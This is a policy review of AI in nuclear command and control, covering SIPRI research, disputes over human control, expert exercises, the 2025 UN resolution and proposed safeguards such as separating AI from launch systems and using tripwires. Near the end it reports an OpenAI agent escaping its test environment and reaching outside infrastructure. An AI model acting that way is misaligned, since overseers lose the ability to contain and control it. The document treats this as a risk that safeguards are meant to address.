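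Military interest has also become more explicit. According to Saltini, the 2023 debate about generative AI in defence did not refer specifically to nuclear weapons. Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026) reports that General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, testified in March 2025 that there were opportunities to bring AI into the "nuclear systems architecture". In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI is being integrated into nuclear weapons systems without the necessary safeguards, and calls for new safety reviews in every nuclear-armed state.

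### SIPRI on AI outside nuclear systems

In May 2019 SIPRI published a volume of Euro-Atlantic perspectives on AI and nuclear risk, edited by Vincent Boulanin. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, by Boulanin and colleagues, followed in June 2020 as the final report of a SIPRI project. Saalman describes the report as an early attempt to map the subject country by country. Chernavskikh's 2024 paper covers the technology and what might slow its adoption, such as unreliable outputs, poor data, inadequate hardware and exposure to cyberattack. Papers on governance, escalation and human control came out in March, June and October 2025, and Saalman's survey of China, India and the United States came out in February 2026. The German foreign ministry funded much of this work.

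The June paper, SIPRI (2025), by Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, has the broadest implications. It argues that AI can contribute to nuclear escalation even if no state puts it into a nuclear system. For example, a state whose satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces could mistake an AI-assisted cyberattack in a conventional operation for an attempt to blind its nuclear forces. AI that advises commanders in a conventional war can also speed up the fighting and distort the information that reaches the head of state. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite a 2024 study in which language models often escalated fictional crises, though the models it tested are now out of date.

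Another danger is that AI makes nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. States rely on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that doubts it could do so may build more weapons or prepare to launch on warning, before enemy warheads land. Chernavskikh and Palayer think that large, varied arsenals will probably survive for now and that smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, are more exposed. However, fear of this capability can have effects well before it exists. A 2024 paper from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suggested that the United States consider mobile land-based missiles, partly because AI might help adversaries find US submarines.

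Su, Wan and colleagues give a recent example. In May 2025 India struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres with BrahMos cruise missiles, which had AI-based guidance. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The case shows how a conventional strike can create a nuclear dilemma, but AI probably played a small part, because a fast missile with older guidance would have left Pakistan just as little time.

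### The dispute over human control

Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they will keep human control over decisions on nuclear use. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) notes that the usual phrase, "human control and involvement", is open to interpretation. It might mean that a person must approve a launch (a human in the loop), that a person supervises and can step in (a human on the loop), or that people also understand and can question the information behind the decision.

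An officer who has to confirm an order is in the loop, but does not have much control if he or she has two minutes and sees only a summary written by AI. The wording that France, Britain and the United States use covers actions critical to "informing" a decision as well as carrying it out, so it could extend to early warning. The three countries have not said which actions count.

The United States promises a human in the loop for nuclear weapons but asks only for "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional ones. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the conventional rule, objects that the word "loop" wrongly suggests someone supervises a weapon until impact. Saalman notes that the two standards are awkward for aircraft and missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. In 2024 China joined the United States in endorsing human control over nuclear use, but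 its November 2025 white paper returned to the broader phrase "relevant weapons systems". In talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has rejected any discussion of "meaningful" control or degrees of human involvement.

Officials from some non-nuclear-weapon states have raised a more basic objection in private, that a pledge of human control might make it seem legitimate for humans to decide to use nuclear weapons. According to Su, Wan and colleagues, this objection helped keep the pledge out of an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023.

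Su, Wan and colleagues want governments to settle what human control requires in each function of NC3. They suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which are not thought to be in operation yet, as an easier early goal. Such a ban would be clearer than a general pledge, but it would not cover AI in warning and decision support. What human control requires was still an open question in November 2026, when the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) addressed how to put it into practice.

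### The case for using AI

There is a serious case that AI would make nuclear command safer. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, observes that early-warning systems are already semi-automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. In the illustration above, cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise the probability that an alarm is real from about 1% to 9% and spare officers nine out of ten false alarms. Some Chinese experts also see stabilising effects. A 2018 Tsinghua University report, which Saalman summarises, argued that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information when they distrust each other, but also raised the concern that it would expose mobile missiles.

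Whether faster warning from AI reduces nuclear risk depends largely on how states use the extra time. If a model identifies a launch two minutes sooner, a leader can use those minutes to check the warning, or the military can plan to fire two minutes earlier. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks.

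Leaders are also unlikely to hand over the launch decision itself. They have little reason to give up so much power, and the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in that decision was "currently impractical". The main exception that military planners considered in the Cold War was an attack that left nobody able to decide. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) nevertheless caution in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A government might want its adversary to believe that retaliation would be automatic. Most of SIPRI's concerns do not depend on delegation. Chernavskikh and Palayer worry more about a leader deciding with information that nobody has properly checked than about a machine replacing the leader.

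### What published sources leave out

Most of this literature records interest in AI rather than its use. A military journal article that praises AI for early warning may be describing a plan, a hope or another country's programme. These are especially hard to tell apart in Chinese academic work, which, as Saalman notes, draws heavily on American writing and systems. A state's silence is no more informative, since it may have no such system or may be keeping one secret.

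Saalman tried to get around official secrecy by using technical, media and industry reports, which give more detail on individual weapons. The survey found AI in many aircraft, satellites and drones with some connection to nuclear forces, and in the maintenance of the American stockpile. However, manufacturers like to advertise AI, and AI-assisted maintenance of a bomber is weak evidence about the system that would order it to attack. Public sources do not show which models a state has connected to its warning systems, how often they raise false alarms, or what an officer would see on the screen and how long the officer would have to question it.

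## Crisis exercises and expert dialogues on AI, and what governments adopted

Published sources can show what governments want from AI, but not how people would treat its advice in a nuclear crisis. Some institutes have therefore run simulated crises with experts, and others have asked experts from the P5 countries what their governments could agree on. Governments have so far adopted little of what these experts recommended beyond a general promise that humans will stay in control.

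### How players treated advice from AI

The two tabletop exercises in Saltini's study for the ELN brought together experts from all five states, including analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from private companies. Participants played decision-makers who believed that an adversary had put AI into its NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools. The organisers wanted to see which steps would escalate or calm the crisis.

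Saltini reports five observations:

- AI gave players more information than they could easily use, and many went back to traditional systems for early warning and even for data analysis.
- Leaders seemed more likely to trust AI's advice when it matched what they already believed.
- Younger participants in particular tended to trust AI's output.
- It often became clear only after a crisis whether an AI system had been reliable, so participants wanted to understand the logic behind its advice and to have strong human supervision.
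- Participants wanted separate early-warning systems that did not all rely on the same AI data.

The second observation is the most troubling. If a leader accepts an AI assessment only when it agrees with him or her, the assessment makes the leader more confident but no better informed. A leader already inclined to attack would readily accept an aggressive recommendation. The request for separate warning systems is well founded, because two systems that rely on the same source are little better than one.

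Exercises like these can reveal a mistake that planners had not thought of, but they can't measure how often leaders would make it. Saltini's account does not include the number of players or how many showed each tendency, and even those figures would be of limited help. If 8 of 12 players had rejected the AI's advice, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 39% to 86%, even if the 12 were a random sample of decision-makers. In practice, the uncertainty is greater because organisers invite people who are interested in the subject, and players in the same room influence each other. The finding about age is especially uncertain because younger experts also tend to have less experience of government.

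Players also know that nobody will die if they are wrong. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls exercises "crucial, yet insufficient". He argues that no current simulation can capture the complexity of nuclear command during a real crisis.

On 22 and 23 September 2025, SIPRI held a workshop in Stockholm that used three scenarios to examine whether military AI creates new risks of nuclear escalation or worsens existing ones. Carnegie Corporation of New York funded the workshop. The diplomats and experts who attended included people from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, so at least two states outside the P5 were represented. Their presence is useful because some of the most dangerous crises, such as the one between India and Pakistan in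 May 2025, do not directly involve the P5. SIPRI's announcement does not give the number of participants, describe the scenarios or report how officials behaved, so by itself it is evidence only that officials are interested. SIPRI promises a publication that will draw on the discussions.

### The Normandy P5 Initiative

The Normandy P5 Initiative has examined in more detail what the five governments should do. It is named after a 2019 manifesto in which Nobel Peace laureates and other thinkers warned of nuclear war by intent, incident or accident. The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, have run it since 2021. Between 2022 and 2024 they held four roundtables in Caen and Geneva, along with online conferences and separate consultations with the five states' disarmament ambassadors.

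The Normandy for Peace programme and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the process. According to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024), the last roundtable brought together political leaders, military officials, strategic experts and AI specialists from the five countries.

The organisers first gave AI its own session in December 2023, then made it their focus for 2024. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) summarises an online meeting in June 2024. The experts noted that the five governments had been unable to agree even on a high-level declaration that humans would remain responsible for decisions on nuclear use. They still thought one was achievable, because the governments had made such statements individually or in a smaller group. They also pointed out that the staff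 who brief a leader might use AI to compile the briefing.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) sets out a longer list of proposals from the roundtable in Geneva in December 2024. Each P5 state would review its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use and regularly inspect the AI in its NC3. Together, the five would add AI terms to the P5 glossary, set up quick communication for when an AI system seems to have malfunctioned, and write guidelines against systems that could start a pre-emptive strike based on a prediction. The experts also wanted senior military leaders and diplomats to meet regularly, and the new experts' track alongside the P5 Process to take up the subject.

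The most sweeping proposal was to keep neural networks out of all military systems because they are unpredictable and "non-deterministic". The second reason is wrong, since engineers can make a trained network give the same output for the same input every time. The difficulty is predicting what it will do with inputs unlike those in its training. The proposal is also unlikely to be adopted, because armed forces already use neural networks widely to recognise images.

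It is not clear how many participants supported it. The organisers wrote the summary themselves, and they warn that experts expressed conflicting views and that it is not a consensus document. Their accounts of the meeting also differ. The Strategic Foresight Group's account would allow "probabilistic AI" to detect threats if leaders had another source to compare it with. A ban on neural networks would rule this out. The Geneva Centre's summary describes transparency about AI as critical, while the Strategic Foresight Group considers it ideal but hard to achieve, because the necessary verification looks impractical in the short term. The lists are therefore best read as ideas that experts from the five countries were willing to discuss.

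### Where the five should discuss AI

In July 2024 diplomats met in Geneva to prepare for the 2026 Review Conference, and many called for more discussion of AI. Supporters hoped a shared interest in avoiding AI accidents would revive talks that had stalled on everything else. Rand (2024), in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, warned that discussing AI could instead set those talks back. The Carnegie Endowment, which published the commentary, takes no institutional positions, so the argument is Rand's own.

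Rand's main concern is linkage, where a state refuses to settle one issue until it wins a concession on another. Russia has repeatedly refused arms control talks with the United States, saying it can't separate them from the rest of the strategic relationship, including the war in Ukraine. A state might similarly refuse to discuss AI in command systems unless its rivals first limited the missiles that threaten its ability to retaliate. Both disputes would then be harder to resolve. Vague talks could also feed exaggerated ideas of what AI can do and so encourage an arms race.

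Rand would instead create a separate forum with technical experts, modelled on the UN group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons. It would start with narrow subjects, such as using AI to analyse satellite images when checking treaty compliance, and pass its results to the P5 Process later. Rand acknowledges that the UN group has failed to agree even on definitions, so the precedent is not very encouraging. Starting with easier subjects would also delay discussion of the one that worries people most.

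The Normandy experts called the P5 Process "the obvious place" for talks on AI in NC3, provided the governments sent the right people and their leaders gave strong direction. Many said the subject could not be discussed apart from cyber and space security, but they also thought a declaration on human responsibility was achievable if governments kept it separate from other disputes.

Saltini proposed using several channels at once. The P5 would hold regular talks on AI and nuclear decisions and adopt the proposed moratorium. For less risky AI, American officials would hold separate talks with China and Russia on human control, while unofficial experts and companies worked out how to test and supervise systems. Saltini also proposed a shared laboratory where the five would look for weaknesses in each other's AI applications. That seems unlikely for anything close to nuclear command, because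 a state would have to show its adversaries where its systems could fail.

People outside the institutes also pushed for action. On 16 July 2026, an assembly of more than 200 people in Rome, including Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders, adopted the Rome Declaration. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, but "reckless" leaves open which uses the treaty would ban. The declaration also calls for better crisis communication and more time for leaders to decide.

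In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin argues that governments should not wait for a treaty. The P5 could adopt a common agenda on human control, communication about AI incidents, and how to treat AI-generated assessments in warning systems. States could start with voluntary exchanges about their national principles and notify each other of exercises that involve autonomous systems. As a minimum standard for human control, Gryazin proposes that decision-makers must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

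Perry World House suggests that states may find it easier to cooperate on AI and nuclear weapons than on other nuclear matters. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement would not go out of date as fast as the models. Much of the technology is also commercial, so governments could refer to public testing standards without revealing secret programmes.

Rand's warning applies more to detailed talks than to a short declaration. The presidents of China and the United States agreed on a sentence about human control in November 2024 despite their many other disputes. However, Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that by September 2026 the nuclear-weapon states had held no sustained discussions on how to put the principle into practice. The five could add AI to their existing talks on doctrine with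 little effort, but formal presentations are a poor way to discuss how warning software fails. National safety reviews, which the Normandy experts, Gryazin and the Rome Declaration all recommend, have the advantage of not needing a forum.

### What the governments have promised

In a 2022 working paper, France, Britain and the United States jointly pledged to maintain human control over both informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is narrower because it covers the decision but not the information behind it.

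Mexico took the subject to the UN General Assembly in 2025. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico's delegate introduced the draft resolution in the disarmament committee and stressed that it would create no new process and cost nothing. The Assembly adopted the resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until all nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies ruling out systems that start decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

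The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. None of the P5 states voted in favour, although each has endorsed some form of human control. The 2026 statements in the table come from national reports to the Review Conference, as quoted in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026).

| State | Vote in December 2025 | Statements on human control of nuclear weapons |
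|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | 2024 statement with the United States |
| France | Against | 2022 joint pledge |
| Russia | Against | 2026 report: human involvement and judgment play a "decisive role" |
| United Kingdom | Against | 2022 joint pledge |
| United States | Against | 2022 joint pledge; 2024 statement with China; 2026 report: a human "in the loop" in all cases |

The American delegation did explain its vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general. According to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it said the text risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier, so its attitude to UN work on AI had hardened. The same objection may explain its vote on the nuclear resolution, but Klare quotes no explanation for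 that vote.

A government could support human control and still object to parts of the nuclear resolution. The resolution's demand covers whole command systems, including communications, whereas the 2022 pledge covers only actions critical to a decision on nuclear use. The resolution also asks states to publish their policies and treats human control as a stopgap until disarmament. France, Britain and Russia may have voted as they did for these reasons or for others. China's abstention fits its usual preference for broad principles over detailed commitments.

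The 2026 Review Conference ended without a final document, so it added no agreed language on AI. The national reports still show some continuity. In its report, the United States promises to keep a human in the loop for both "informing and executing" the president's decisions, which preserves the broad scope of the 2022 pledge under a different administration. Other countries have also kept up their pressure. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

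### Signs of the experts' influence

Very little of this work meets the test for influence on governments, which requires an official citation, borrowed wording or a changed agenda. The 2022 pledge came before both the ELN's exercises and the Normandy sessions on AI. Biden and Xi made their statement between the two Normandy meetings of 2024. The experts called for a declaration by all five states at the June meeting, and in December they welcomed the statement by two of them. The organisers could have passed the idea to governments when they consulted ambassadors, but it was already common and the 2022 pledge was an obvious model.

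The American and Russian reports of 2026 come a little closer to Saltini's recommendation that the five states use such reports to describe how they manage the risks of AI. The passages that Kimball quotes affirm human control but do not explain how the two states test their systems or what they do when one fails. The US State Department funded Saltini's study, so it could at least have known of the proposal.

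The UN resolution most clearly reflects the think tank research. Its preamble mentions automation bias, hallucinations and shorter response times, which researchers had been writing about for years. The resolution cites UN documents and government statements but no institute, so the ideas can't be credited to any one project. Four of the P5 states voted against it.

There is no public sign that the P5 have adopted the proposals addressed to them as a group, such as the moratorium, the new glossary terms or the declaration on human responsibility. Officials may have discussed some of them in private, including at their meeting in October 2026.

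### Firebreaks

The Firebreaks project tries to turn the promise of human control into specific safeguards. The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network (ELN) run it with money from Carnegie Corporation of New York. According to the ELN's *Firebreaks* page, specialists in AI and nuclear operations will draw up policy options and test them for the United States, partly through tabletop exercises. The ELN will then help assess whether these options would suit other nuclear-armed states.

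The need for detail has grown as the US military has become more open about using AI. Kimball quotes the commander of US nuclear forces, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing large streams of data. The statement does not show that AI is part of the missile-warning system.

Kimball's July 2026 speech, in which he credited the project's researchers, gives an idea of what the safeguards might be. States would physically separate AI used for early warning from the systems that can authorise a launch. Automatic "tripwires" would block any action leading to nuclear use unless a human had approved it. Militaries would not use AI to choose targets for nuclear war plans or to propose new ones during a nuclear war. In the September editorial, Kimball also called for independent audits and regular reports by military officials.

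These proposals are much more precise than a promise to keep a human in the loop. Physical separation would help against a system that acts beyond its authority. Gryazin illustrates this danger with an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment in 2026 and reached outside infrastructure. Separation would help little against a false warning, because an officer can still read the warning on a screen and report an attack. The ban on AI in targeting deals with part of that problem, but it would be as hard to verify as the moratorium.

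The armed forces would probably resist tripwires because they want a valid launch order to go through even when an attack has damaged the command system, and a faulty tripwire could block that order. Tabletop exercises could help show how commanders weigh this risk against that of an unapproved launch, but engineers would still have to test how often tripwires fail.
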